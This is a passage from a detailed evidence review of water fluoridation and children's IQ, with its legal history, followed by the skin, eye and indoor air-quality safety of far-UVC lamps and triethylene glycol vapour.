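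In a Milbank Quarterly essay, the sociologist Dalton Conley (2025) calls fluoridation "the great equalizer". He argues that poor children gain most from it because they see dentists less and use fluoride toothpaste less regularly. His reasoning is plausible, but Cochrane found too little evidence to say whether fluoridation narrows the gap in decay between rich and poor. Its 2015 review also estimated that about 12 per cent of people would have fluorosis noticeable enough to bother them at 0.7 mg/L, the level now recommended in the United States.

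### Fluoride and children's intelligence

The current dispute grew out of studies in places with far more natural fluoride than any city adds. In *Developmental Fluoride Neurotoxicity*, Choi, Sun and colleagues (2012) pooled 27 of these studies, many from China, that compared children in high- and low-exposure areas. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a US government body that evaluates chemical hazards, published a review of more than 70 studies. The NTP concluded with "moderate confidence" that higher exposure, such as water with more than 1.5 mg/L, is associated with lower IQ in children. It found too little evidence to judge whether 0.7 mg/L affects IQ.

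In January 2025 the scientists behind the review followed it with a statistical analysis. Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025), in *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores*, pooled 74 studies and again found lower IQ with higher exposure. The results near ordinary levels depended on how researchers measured fluoride:

- When they measured it in water, the association remained in groups exposed to less than 2 mg/L but disappeared below 1.5.
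- When they measured it in urine, the association remained even below 1.5 mg/L.
- Among the studies least likely to be biased, it remained below 1.5 mg/L by either measure.

Fluoride in urine comes from food and toothpaste as well as water, so 1.5 mg/L in urine and 1.5 mg/L in water represent different exposures. Each side in the dispute tends to quote the result that supports its position.

Much of the underlying research is poor. According to HealthDay's *Review Shows Inverse Link Between Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ* (2025), 52 of the 74 studies had a high risk of bias, and 64 measured fluoride and IQ at the same time instead of following children over years. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that 45 were from China, and none was from the United States. Children in villages with high-fluoride wells may also have worse schools, poorer nutrition or more lead in their surroundings. These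 weaknesses cast more doubt on extending the conclusion about high doses to low ones than on the conclusion itself, which many studies in different countries support.

The main study suggesting harm at usual levels, *Association Between Maternal Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy and IQ Scores in Offspring* (Green, Lanphear and colleagues, 2019), followed 512 mothers and their children in Canada. For each extra 1 mg/L of fluoride in a pregnant woman's urine, her son's IQ was about 4.5 points lower. Daughters showed no such loss, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

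*Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water*, a European assessment from July 2025, weighed the best studies that followed children whose water contained 0.7 to 1.4 mg/L of fluoride. Two suggested lower IQ and two did not. The reported losses of 1 to 4 points could come from other differences between families, such as parents' education. In *Fluoride and Neurodevelopmental Hazard Modelling*, Kumar, Moss and colleagues go further and reassure the public that fluoridation has not affected cognition. They cite studies from five countries that found no deficit at low exposure, and report that children's IQ in Calgary did not improve after the city stopped fluoridating its water. One of the Australian studies, *Early Childhood Exposures to Fluorides and Cognitive Neurodevelopment* by Do, Sawyer and colleagues (2024), combined childhood exposure histories with a standard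 adult intelligence test. In *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ*, Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025) reply that the association with lower IQ persists below 1.5 mg/L in the high-quality studies.

| Fluoride in drinking water | Evidence on children's IQ |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5 mg/L | Lower IQ, with moderate confidence (NTP) |
| 0.7 to 1.4 mg/L | Inconsistent: two cohorts found an association, two did not |
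| 0.7 mg/L, the US level | Too little evidence to judge (NTP); later American research found no harm |

### How small an effect could be missed

If fluoridation does lower IQ, the average loss is probably small. In the Canadian study, pregnant women in fluoridated cities had about 0.29 mg/L more fluoride in their urine than women elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues estimated a loss of 1.63 IQ points for each 1 mg/L in urine, which would make the average loss from fluoridation about half a point. The Canadian study's estimate for boys would make it 1.3 points. Both calculations assume that fluoride causes the lower IQ scores and that the effect is proportional to dose, even at low doses.

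A loss of half an IQ point is very hard to detect. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a study would need about 16,000 children with fluoridated water and 16,000 without to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it, even if the groups were otherwise alike. The total loss across the roughly 70 per cent of Americans who drink fluoridated water would still be substantial.

Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2026), in *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course*, looked for such a loss in 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. The state had kept their school IQ scores, and researchers later tested their thinking at intervals up to age 80. After adjusting for family background and type of community, Warren and colleagues found no sign that people with fluoridated water did worse at any age. Only 2 of 45 comparisons were statistically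 significant, about as many as chance would produce.

A simple comparison of the 2,595 people exposed from birth with the 3,614 never exposed has a margin of error of about three-quarters of an IQ point, or somewhat more because pupils from the same school resemble each other. That would make a loss of several points very unlikely, but the comparison could miss a loss of half a point.

But the study counted people as exposed from birth if their county had at least one untreated well with enough natural fluoride, whether or not they drank from it. Misclassifying people this way usually makes a real effect look smaller. This problem affects the other exposed groups less, but they first drank fluoridated water at about age 8 or 14, so they provide little evidence about exposure during pregnancy or infancy. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, on nearly 27,000 Americans, also found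 no harm, but it measured school achievement instead of IQ and had to assume that pupils had never moved.

The evidence is therefore good enough to rule out 0.7 mg/L lowering the average child's IQ by several points, but it can't yet rule out a loss of a point or less. Conley asks why low doses shouldn't have a smaller version of the effect seen at high doses, as with alcohol. They might, but the body can also tolerate small amounts of many substances that harm it in large ones, and the studies so far can't distinguish these possibilities.

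The possible harm matters more now than it would have in 1950, because the benefit has shrunk. A small chance of losing half an IQ point may be acceptable if fluoridation saves two teeth per child from decay, but it is harder to accept if the average saving is a quarter of a tooth, particularly when toothpaste offers much of the protection without having to be swallowed.

### From Stevens Point to Congress

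Resistance began before anyone had linked fluoride to IQ. In 1949 the council of Stevens Point, Wisconsin, approved fluoridation, rejected it in July and approved it again in November. A local poet, Alexander Wallace, collected enough signatures to force a referendum. In May 1950, before the vote, the council secretly ordered fluoridation to begin. Wallace found out, held rallies, and accused outsiders of wanting to experiment on the town. On 19 September residents rejected fluoridation by 3,705 votes to 2,166.

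Distillations describes this result as a model for campaigns elsewhere. Opponents learned that voters disliked being part of anything experimental, and scientists' calls for more research helped them argue that fluoridation was experimental. By the late 1950s some right-wing groups were describing fluoridation as a communist plot. The more common objections concerned safety and government power, and they continued after the Cold War. In 2000, 26 American cities held referendums on fluoridation, and only 12 approved it.

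Dean had trouble with a milder objection, about stained teeth. At congressional hearings in 1952, he promised that no child would have objectionable staining at 1 mg/L. The committee's lawyer asked who would decide what was objectionable. Dean's promise had presented a judgement about appearance as if it were a measurement, and children and their parents might have judged differently. Fluorosis became more common as toothpaste and other products added to children's fluoride intake. *Dental fluorosis and self-reported depression among young adults in the United States* notes that in 2015 the Public Health Service replaced its recommended range of 0.7 to 1.2 mg/L with a single level of 0.7. Officials had proposed this change in 2011, and opponents took it as proof that they had been right, though it could equally be called a sensible but late correction.

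### The court case and the state bans

In 2016, organisations and individuals asked EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets citizens petition the agency about chemicals. EPA refused, and they sued. On 24 September 2024, after two trials, Judge Edward Chen ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L posed an unreasonable risk and ordered the agency to respond. Chen wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that his finding "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious". The Act's standard is unreasonable risk, which is a lower threshold than proof of injury.

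His reasoning depended partly on a safety margin. Toxicologists usually want people's exposure to be at most a tenth of the lowest dose known to cause harm, because some people are more sensitive than others. Fluoridated water falls well short of that margin, since 1.5 mg/L is only about twice its level of 0.7 mg/L, and even 4 mg/L is less than six times as much. But a tenfold margin below 1.5 mg/L would be 0.15 mg/L, and water that Arnold and colleagues called "fluoride-free" could contain up to 0.2 mg/L. Applying the rule strictly would therefore rule out some untreated lake water as well as fluoridated water.

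ADA News' *ADA calls for EPA to appeal on fluoride* quotes Chen as finding ample support for a risk of losing more than four IQ points. His ruling used a pooled analysis in which each 0.28 mg/L of fluoride in a pregnant woman's urine corresponded to a one-point loss in her child's IQ. By that measure, a four-point loss would take about 1.1 mg/L from all sources, and the 0.29 mg/L that fluoridation seems to add would account for about one of those points.

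Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025. *Community water fluoridation has no negative impact*, an account of the Wisconsin study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that officials there cited research linking fluoridation to lower IQ. The bans went further than the NTP's findings, which included no conclusion about fluoride at 0.7 mg/L.

EPA, meanwhile, was defending its refusal to act. It appealed Chen's decision in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration continued the appeal on legal grounds (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*). In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set aside the decision on 21 May 2026, holding that Chen had taken over the case from the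 parties. After the first trial, he had waited a year and a half for new studies and the NTP review, although both sides had agreed not to present that review and later asked him to rule without it.

Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* calls the decision "important, but narrow", because the judges did not consider whether 0.7 mg/L is safe. They sent the case back to Chen with instructions to use only the record of the first trial. E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* quotes the opponents' lawyer, Michael Connett, complaining that this record stops in August 2020. It therefore excludes both the NTP's final review, which helped his side, and the Wisconsin study, which would have hurt it. Limiting the evidence in this way has a good purpose in a lawsuit, but it makes a court a poor place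 to settle a question on which important studies appear every year. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) shows that Justice Elena Kagan gave the opponents until 18 October 2026 to seek a further appeal.

EPA's review of fluoride may matter more. In August 2026 the agency released a protocol for assessing fluoride's toxicity, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*. The protocol sets out how scientists will choose and weigh studies, and contains no conclusions about fluoride's safety. The review falls under the Safe Drinking Water Act, which EPA uses to limit fluoride in drinking water to 4 mg/L, whether natural or added. A much lower limit could end fluoridation, and would also affect towns whose water naturally contains fluoride. The American Dental Association asked the agency in May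 to include the newest studies of cognition, according to ADA News' *ADA calls for deliberative approach in EPA fluoride review*.

In April 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who opposes fluoridation, said he would tell the CDC to stop recommending it. The CDC had named fluoridation one of the ten great public health achievements of the twentieth century. Its advice is influential but not legally binding, because state and local governments decide whether to fluoridate their water.

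### Consent, dose and other sources

People can't easily refuse fluoride in their tap water. Supporters answer that nobody chooses the rest of their water treatment either, and that fluoridation helps children whose parents can't afford dentists. But chlorine also protects other people, since an untreated supply can spread an infection from one household to another, whereas a neighbour's tooth decay harms nobody else. Conley credits fluoridation with large benefits but accepts that it conflicts with informed consent.

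A more technical objection is that engineers control the concentration of fluoride in the water but not the dose each person receives. At 0.7 mg/L, an adult weighing 70 kilograms who drinks two litres a day receives 0.02 milligrams per kilogram. A baby weighing 5 kilograms who drinks 0.8 litres of formula made with this water receives 0.11 milligrams per kilogram, more than five times as much. Supporters reply that the recommended level allows for such variation, and that the main proven harm at that level is mild staining of the teeth. That was a good answer when staining was the only concern, but if effects on the brain are possible, the average dose matters less than the dose received by the most exposed infants and pregnant women. Targeted advice for these groups would cost little.

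Opponents also point out that people now get fluoride from toothpaste, which few had in 1945. The reduction to 0.7 mg/L was partly a response to this extra intake. Many opponents accept that fluoride prevents decay but want people to apply it to their teeth instead of drinking it. Whether toothpaste makes fluoridation unnecessary depends on who uses it. A city that stopped fluoridation without offering children another source could expect more decay, as Calgary's experience suggests. It could instead pay for brushing in schools or fluoride varnish, but these programmes require staff and regular attendance, unlike fluoridation.

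### How much the early endorsement explains

The timing suggests that the endorsement did not create the distrust. Residents of Grand Rapids complained before any fluoride had reached them. In Stevens Point the fight began in 1949, a year before the national endorsement, and the council's secret order gave Wallace an argument that better evidence about teeth could not have rebutted. Distrust also came from fear of communism, which had nothing to do with the science.

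Completing the trial would not have prevented the dispute over IQ either, because its dentists were counting damaged teeth, and another nine years of counts would not have shown whether fluoride affects intelligence. Comparing school intelligence tests from a few hundred children in Grand Rapids and a few hundred in Muskegon would have been enough to reveal a gap of four points, but not to prove that fluoride had caused it. A loss of half a point would have been too small to detect in two cities of that size.

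The endorsement did contribute to distrust in a narrower way. It committed the Public Health Service to a conclusion before its own trial was finished, making the body responsible for finding any harm an advocate of the measure. It also gave opponents a valid complaint. More than 70 years later, Michigan Enjoyer's *Can Grand Rapids Get the Flouride Out of Its Water* still mentions Muskegon's early exit from the study when making the case against fluoride. Supporters can answer that the first six years had already settled the question of decay, but they can't provide the full comparison because officials abandoned it.

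Nobody has measured how much each of these causes matters to people who distrust fluoridation, so any ranking is a judgement. Secrecy and politics best explain the defeats of the 1950s, while the IQ studies best explain the bans of 2025. The early endorsement probably made both somewhat worse. Jersey City's water company started chlorination in secret on thinner evidence, and public resistance faded within a few years. But chlorination addressed typhoid, which was killing people there, while fluoridation offered voters only fewer cavities in return for a risk they could not assess.

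## Skin, eye and air-quality studies of far-UVC and glycol vapour

The atmosphere absorbs all of the sun's UVC, so researchers cannot study people with long natural exposure to far-UVC, as they could with towns that drank natural fluoride for generations before any city added it. What they know about far-UVC's safety comes from cells, animals and small groups of volunteers. Triethylene glycol (TEG) has a somewhat longer record, because scientists kept animals in its vapour in the 1940s and theatre crews have worked in glycol fog for decades.

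### Why the light stops in dead skin

The outer layer of skin consists of dead, protein-rich cells and is 8 to 20 micrometres thick. It absorbs far-UVC, mostly through the peptide bonds in its proteins. The dividing cells in which skin cancer probably begins lie deeper, at the bottom of the living epidermis and in the hair follicles.

According to *207-nm UV Light*, tissue absorbs half of 207 nanometre (nm) light within about 0.3 micrometres and half of 250 nm light within about 3 micrometres. At those rates, 8 micrometres of tissue would let through about 16 per cent of the 250 nm light, but only about one part in 100 million of the 207 nm light.

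The usual far-UVC lamps emit at 222 nm. *On the Use of Far-UVC Radiation for Disinfection* (Udovicic, Sperfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment on skin from two plastic-surgery patients. Each sample received a dose of 100 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), which is the light's intensity multiplied by the exposure time. The researchers looked for dimers, neighbouring DNA bases that ultraviolet light has fused together, which can lead to skin cancer if cells don't repair them. They found dimers in 45 per cent of the living skin cells at 254 nm, in 8 per cent at 233 nm and in none at 222 nm. Safety results for 222 nm lamps therefore don't automatically apply to the newer light-emitting diodes that work at around 233 nm.

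The eye has no layer of dead cells to absorb far-UVC, and tears absorb little of it, so the light reaches living cells on the surface of the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The eye is protected because it sheds these cells within a day or two, and because the stem cells that replace them lie under at least three layers of cells at the cornea's edge. Animal experiments suggest that 222 nm light stops near the surface at ordinary doses, but many of them used rats or pigs, and a pig's cornea is more than one and a half times as thick as a person's. Udovicic and colleagues describe a simulation, based on human dimensions, which suggests that enough light to damage DNA reaches the middle of the cornea's outer tissue.

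### Two exposure limits

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) published its limits for ultraviolet light in 2004, and European Union worker-protection rules follow them. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), an association of workplace-health specialists, had the same limits until it raised its own for 2022.

SLAC's *Non-laser UV Source Safety* (2024), a guide from an American physics laboratory, explains how UV exposure limits work. Each wavelength has a weight that reflects how harmful it is, and a worker's weighted dose must stay below 3 mJ/cm² a day. ICNIRP's weight for 222 nm is about 0.13, so a person may receive 22.7 mJ/cm² a day at that wavelength, usually rounded to 23. ACGIH kept the total of 3 but changed the weights, and now has separate ones for eyes and skin.

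| Limit for 222 nm light | Dose in eight hours (mJ/cm²) | Constant light that would reach it (µW/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| ICNIRP, skin and eyes | 22.7 | 0.8 |
| ACGIH, eyes | 160.7 | 5.5 |
| ACGIH, skin, if the eyes are not exposed | 479 | 16.6 |

The last column, in microwatts per square centimetre (µW/cm²), comes from the Columbia University team whose air measurements appear below. A ceiling lamp delivers much less far-UVC to the eyes than to the top of the head. In one experiment with a mannequin, the eyes received 5.8 per cent as much on average.

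The old limits depended heavily on experiments that D. G. Pitts published in 1973. He found that light between 215 and 225 nm inflamed the cornea at doses of 46 mJ/cm² in rabbits, 21 in other primates and 10 in people. Sliney and Stuck (2021) argued in *A Need to Revise Human Exposure Limits for Ultraviolet UV-C Radiation* that the limits were too conservative. Pitts's equipment let through a wide band of wavelengths, so light at more harmful wavelengths could have caused some of the injuries.

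Experiments with filtered lamps supported ACGIH's higher exposure limits for far-UVC. *Re-Evaluation of Rat Corneal Damage by Short-Wavelength UV* put the threshold for damage to rats' corneas at 5,000 mJ/cm² for 222 nm light. In *Expanding the focus of UVC light as an infection prevention tool*, Kaidzu and Tanito, who worked on the rat experiments, think their animal data may have been critical to ACGIH's decision. For skin, Eadie, Barnard and colleagues (2021), in *Extreme Exposure to Filtered Far-UVC*, reported no redness on one person's forearms at doses up to 18,000 mJ/cm², although 6,000 mJ/cm² turned the skin yellow for up to a day.

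ACGIH's eye limit is about a thirtieth of the rat threshold, but 16 times the dose at which Pitts reported injuries in people. The limit's safety therefore depends on Sliney and Stuck being right about the old measurements. In the most direct test, *Interventional human ocular safety experiments for 222-nm far-ultraviolet-C lamp irradiation*, five volunteers received up to 75 mJ/cm² in the eyes. None had clinically significant inflammation of the cornea or lasting damage over six months. Some had watery or uncomfortable eyes, redness and mild pain, which began about two hours after the light came on and passed within half a day. These results suggest that Pitts's figure of 10 mJ/cm² is too low for pure 222 nm light, but the highest dose tested was less than half of what ACGIH now allows every working day.

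Udovicic and colleagues also question the measurements behind the new limits. Several of the studies used a meter factory-calibrated for 172 nm light, and its readings at 222 nm are wrong unless researchers correct them. *Extending the acute skin response spectrum to include the far-UVC*, a later experiment with better-documented measurements, estimated that an acute reaction in mouse skin requires 1,162 mJ/cm² at 222 nm, 2.4 times ACGIH's skin limit. The experiment did not look for DNA damage, which can occur at doses too low to redden skin.

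ICNIRP has so far kept its 2004 limits. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists no revision but describes forthcoming guidance on long-term ultraviolet exposure, covering cataracts, eye tumours and skin cancer. It also describes work on laser limits that will address long exposure below 280 nm. The two bodies' limits most likely differ because ACGIH acted on new evidence about short-term injury, whereas ICNIRP is still working on harms that build up over years.

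Both bodies designed their limits for workers. ICNIRP accepts that the limits might apply to the public with due caution, but not to people who are unusually sensitive to light or take medicines that make them so. *Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people* (2023), advice from Germany's radiation-protection commission (SSK), adds that meeting the limits isn't always enough to protect even workers in vulnerable groups. Employers can make special arrangements for these workers, but shoppers may not know that a lamp is on.

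### Long exposures in mice and people

The longest experiments on 222 nm light have found no cancer and no lasting eye damage.

| Who was exposed | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 hairless mice | 55 to 400 a day, five days a week | 66 weeks | No skin cancer or other skin lesions |
| Mice unable to repair dimers, nine per group | 50 or 100, twice a week | 10 weeks, then 15 weeks of observation | No tumours |
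| Six ophthalmologists | About 2.8 a day | 12 months | No eye damage |
| Four of the same ophthalmologists | Below 22 in eight hours | 36 months | No eye damage |

In the 66-week experiment, which Udovicic and colleagues summarise, mice on the highest dose received 132,000 mJ/cm² in total. A person exposed to ICNIRP's limit on 250 days a year would take 23 years to accumulate that dose, and a person exposed to ACGIH's eye limit as often would take just over three years. Researchers examined the eyes of 48 mice on the 66-week schedule and found no significant difference in eyesight, eye pressure or the growth of blood vessels into the cornea.

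These are high doses, but a total delivered in 15 months may not have the same effect as the same total spread over decades. There were also too few mice to rule out a small risk. If the light gave skin cancer to 3 per cent of mice, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases among 96. Even a much lower risk would matter greatly in a population of millions.

In *Long-term Effects of 222-nm ultraviolet radiation C Sterilizing Lamps on Mice*, Yamano, Kunisada and colleagues (2020) addressed the problem of small numbers by using mice that get skin cancer very easily because they lack a gene that helps cells repair dimers. People with the equivalent inherited disorder have more than 10,000 times the usual risk of common skin cancers before the age of 20. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 25 mJ/cm² of longer-wavelength ultraviolet light once a week caused tumours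 in 80 per cent of such mice. None of those given 222 nm light developed a tumour, and neither did normal mice given 500 mJ/cm² of it three times a week.

Finding no tumours in a group of nine mice rules out an effect as strong as that of the longer wavelengths, but not a moderate one. If each mouse had a 28 per cent chance of developing tumours, a group of nine would still have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none. These mice lack a gene that repairs a particular kind of DNA damage, which makes them unusually sensitive to that damage. If far-UVC harmed DNA in another way, they might be no more sensitive to it than ordinary mice.

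The human studies took place at Shimane University Hospital in Japan, where staff installed two lamps in an eye clinic's examination room in July 2020. The six ophthalmologists spent an average of 6.7 hours a week there in the first year. In *Ocular safety of 222-nm far-ultraviolet-c full-room germicidal irradiation*, Sugihara, Kaidzu and colleagues (2024) reported 36-month results for the four who were still using the room. Their eyesight remained stable, and none developed a cataract or a growth on the surface of the eye. The density of cells lining the inside of the cornea, which the body can't easily replace, hardly changed, averaging 2,689 per square millimetre in the right eye at the start and 2,671 at the end.

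This is useful evidence that low doses don't irritate or gradually damage healthy adult eyes. But it covers only 12 person-years, with exposure of about an hour a day at doses well below even ICNIRP's limit. A schoolchild or office worker could spend five times as long under the lamps each week. Employees of the lamp maker Ushio co-wrote both this study and the one on repair-deficient mice. Both studies used the type of meter that Udovicic and colleagues criticise, so the doses are less certain than they look.

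Two other studies looked for immediate reactions. *222 nm Far-UVC from filtered Krypton-Chloride excimer lamps* found no significant eye discomfort among 38 people in a simulated office, but measured the light only at the top of their heads. In a 2025 study, researchers tested the skin of patients whose conditions make them react badly to light. Many reacted to longer wavelengths, but none reacted to 222 nm light at doses up to 23 mJ/cm². This is reassuring about rashes in a group that ICNIRP's exposure limits don't cover, but the researchers gave only single doses and didn't test the patients' eyes.

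### Findings that point the other way

Not all laboratory results are reassuring. Ong, Wee and colleagues (2022), in *222-Nanometer Far-UVC Exposure Results in DNA Damage and Transcriptional Changes*, exposed human retinal cells in a dish to UVC at 222, 254 or 277 nm for up to an hour. Many cells died at 254 and 277 nm. At 222 nm the cells survived and had no dimers, but more of them carried γH2AX, a marker that appears where both strands of DNA have broken and the cell is trying to repair them. The marker was still common two days later. Activity of two tumour-suppressor genes fell for up to three days and had recovered by the sixth.

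The hour-long dose was about 263 mJ/cm², and nothing shielded the cells. In a living eye, far-UVC doesn't reach the retina, which lies behind the cornea and lens, so the experiment is not evidence that lamps damage the retina. The result matters because skin cells showed the same pattern, and most safety studies count dimers and would miss breaks of this kind. The 2026 experiment on skin from two patients did test for γH2AX and found none at 222 nm. This suggests that the skin's dead outer layer protects against this damage too, but cells at the surface of the eye have no such layer.

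Experiments on corneas are therefore more worrying than those on retinal cells. In laboratory-grown human corneal tissue, 150 mJ/cm² left dimers in about a quarter of the cells, mostly near the surface, and the cells had repaired few of them a day later. Four such doses, two hours apart, roughly doubled the share of damaged cells. In a donated human cornea, 40 mJ/cm² damaged 60 per cent of the cells in the outer tissue, though storage had thinned that tissue to about half its normal thickness. Both single doses are below ACGIH's eye limit. The eye would shed the damaged cells nearest the surface within days, but a permanent lamp would cause new damage every day.

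The changes in skin were smaller. In 20 volunteers, 500 mJ/cm² caused no redness but a slight, statistically significant increase in dimers. Mice that received 25 mJ/cm² a day for 40 days had no DNA damage, but made slightly more of an enzyme associated with skin ageing. Yamano and colleagues saw the skin of their repair-deficient mice thicken after a single dose of 1,000 mJ/cm². At ten times that dose, they compared an ordinary filtered lamp with one that blocked almost all of the remaining longer wavelengths. The better filter prevented most of the DNA damage and thickening, which means that impurities in the light caused much of the harm at very high doses.

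Reviewers of mostly the same experiments reach different conclusions. *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* supports using the lamps within existing limits but calls for long trials at high doses. Udovicic and colleagues, several of whom helped to prepare SSK's advice, find the evidence insufficient for public indoor spaces, though they assume that far-UVC does not raise the risk of skin cancer. Their main concerns are eyes, damaged skin, children and the lack of long studies in people. The dead outer layer of skin is 30 per cent thinner in infants than in adults. The evidence for safety is strong for healthy adult skin at doses within ICNIRP's limit. For eyes that receive between 23 and 160 mJ/cm² every day, the evidence comes from rats and a few volunteers.

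### How the lamps make ozone and particles

Light with a wavelength below 242 nm can split an oxygen molecule into two atoms. Each atom joins another oxygen molecule to form ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs. Upper-room lamps mainly emit light at 254 nm, whose photons have too little energy to split oxygen.

Ozone reacts with limonene, a citrus scent common in indoor products, to form heavier compounds that can collect into fine particles. It also reacts with the oils on people's skin, releasing compounds such as decanal and 4-oxopentanal into the air.

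Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, measured these effects in a small, windowless conference room at Columbia University with 1.3 air changes an hour. Outdoor ozone made the background level drift between 2 and 20 parts per billion (ppb) during a day, so they compared the room with a lounge next door. They tested one lamp, a model its maker recommends for a room that size, then four stronger lamps with about 14 times the total output.

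The room had 2.6 ppb less ozone than the lounge with the four lamps off and 7.0 ppb more with them on, a change of 9.5 ppb. Hosseini Narouei and colleagues report no significant change with the single lamp, but on average the room went from 3.4 ppb below the lounge with the lamp off to 0.6 ppb below with it on, a change of 2.7 ppb. If ozone rises in proportion to lamp output, the single lamp should have added only about 0.7 ppb, so something else may have caused the rest. The single lamp probably made some ozone, but too little to measure reliably against the changing background.

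The single lamp had no visible effect on particles. With four lamps the number of particles rose by 16 per cent, but this came from one set of measurements and could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The four lamps were also too bright for an occupied room. At 1.8 metres, their calculated intensity averaged 4.1 µW/cm², and the peak of 9.0 was well above ACGIH's eight-hour eye limit. Even the single lamp peaked at 0.9, slightly above ICNIRP's limit.

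*The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry* (Carter, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) used a computer model with about 20,000 chemical reactions to simulate a classroom of 20 children and a teacher. With 0.5 air changes an hour, lamps averaging 1, 3 and 5 µW/cm² raised ozone by 1.4, 5.5 and 7.9 ppb. The next table gives the average increase over the school day in ozone and 14 other pollutants or groups of pollutants combined.

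| Average light in the room | 0.125 air changes an hour | 0.5 air changes an hour | 2 air changes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µW/cm² | 2.1 ppb | 1.7 ppb | 1.1 ppb |
| 3 µW/cm² | 6.8 ppb | 5.2 ppb | 3.3 ppb |
| 5 µW/cm² | 11.2 ppb | 8.7 ppb | 5.5 ppb |

Lamps at 254 nm added 0.4 ppb at most. An empty classroom had about three times as much ozone as a full one, because skin and its oils remove ozone from the air. A low ozone reading in a crowded room can therefore mean that the ozone has already reacted to form other compounds. The products included acrolein, an irritant. It reached 0.43 ppb, above the CDC's limits for longer exposures, in an empty and almost unventilated classroom under the brightest lamps. The highest increase Carter and colleagues report with people present was 0.14 ppb.

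The model may underestimate the air-quality problem. When Carter and colleagues tested it against measurements in a real office, it predicted that ozone would form at 3.2 ppb an hour, but the measured rate was 4.5 ppb an hour. It also leaves out particles. On the other hand, an average of 5 µW/cm² is 25 times the average from Columbia's single lamp, which was 0.2 µW/cm².

### Why ozone results differ, and what ventilation and filters change

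Published ozone results range from almost nothing to 80 ppb, mainly because the rooms differ. In a sealed Teflon chamber, a 222 nm lamp produced about 22 ppb an hour, and the level reached 80 ppb after four hours. Ozone accumulated because Teflon hardly reacts with it and no air entered or left. In a furnished room, carpets, paint and people remove ozone, and there is some ventilation.

Once the level is steady, a lamp raises ozone by its production rate divided by the sum of the ventilation rate and the rate at which surfaces and reactions remove ozone. Suppose a lamp makes 20 ppb of ozone an hour and the room's surfaces remove it at a rate of 1.5 per hour, which is within the range for carpeted rooms. With 0.5 air changes an hour, the lamp adds 20 ÷ 2, or 10 ppb. With 3 air changes an hour, it adds 20 ÷ 4.5, or 4.4 ppb.

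Estimates of how much ozone a lamp produces depend heavily on how fast the room removes it, which is hard to measure. Hosseini Narouei and colleagues calculated that their single lamp could have been producing 5 to 36 ppb of ozone an hour, depending on what they assumed about the carpet and furniture. With a low but plausible removal rate, the estimate fell to zero.

Ventilation also brings in ozone from outdoors. If the outdoor air contains 30 ppb, the room in this example would get 7.5 ppb from outdoors at 0.5 air changes an hour and 20 ppb at 3. The higher ventilation rate would dilute the lamp's ozone but raise the total from 17.5 to about 24 ppb. A charcoal filter removes ozone from both sources. If one cleaned the room's air at a rate equal to 3 changes an hour, with ventilation still at 0.5, the lamp would add 4 ppb and the total would be 7 ppb.

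Ventilation still removes particles and the compounds that ozone forms indoors, and it dilutes viruses. In the occupied classroom that Carter and colleagues studied, raising ventilation from 0.5 to 2 air changes an hour reduced the lamps' combined pollution by a little over a third. Carter and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that nobody should ventilate less because they have the lamps. The simplest way to limit ozone is to use no more light than disinfection requires, since a lamp's ozone rises with its output.

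### The vapour of triethylene glycol

With TEG, people breathe the disinfectant itself. Recent chamber experiments used 0.012 milligrams per cubic metre. At that concentration, an office worker who breathed 5 cubic metres of air in a working day would inhale 0.06 milligrams. The toxicity tests of the 1940s covered doses well above this.

The most important of those tests was done at the University of Chicago, where Oswald Robertson and colleagues kept monkeys and rats in TEG vapour for 12 to 18 months, at concentrations up to the most that air can hold. They reported in 1947 that the animals' growth, blood, fertility and organs were much like those of untreated animals, though the monkeys' faces became dry after several months in saturated air. Eighteen months is a large part of a rat's life, so in that respect the test was more demanding than any yet done on far-UVC in people. But a test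 on healthy animals can't show whether the vapour would trigger asthma, and pathologists in 1947 could not look for subtle changes in cells. The hospital trials of the time mainly counted infections, so they reveal little about harm that develops slowly.

Germany's workplace limit for TEG is 1,000 milligrams per cubic metre, while the American entertainment industry's standard for theatrical fog allows an average of 10 milligrams of glycols per cubic metre over eight hours. Even the stricter limit is more than 800 times the concentration in the chamber experiments. To keep every corner of a room treated, a real dispenser might need to release more TEG than the experiments used, so the margin in practice could be smaller.

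The main evidence of irritation comes from theatre workers. In a 2005 study by Varughese and colleagues of 101 people in British Columbia's entertainment industry, those with more exposure to glycol fog on the day of testing had more coughing and dry throats, and those who worked closest to the fog machines had poorer lung function. The fogs were droplets, often of several glycols, and some machines used mineral oil, so the study can't isolate the effect of TEG vapour. It does show that a substance that is safe to swallow, or safe for rats, may still be uncomfortable to breathe at work.

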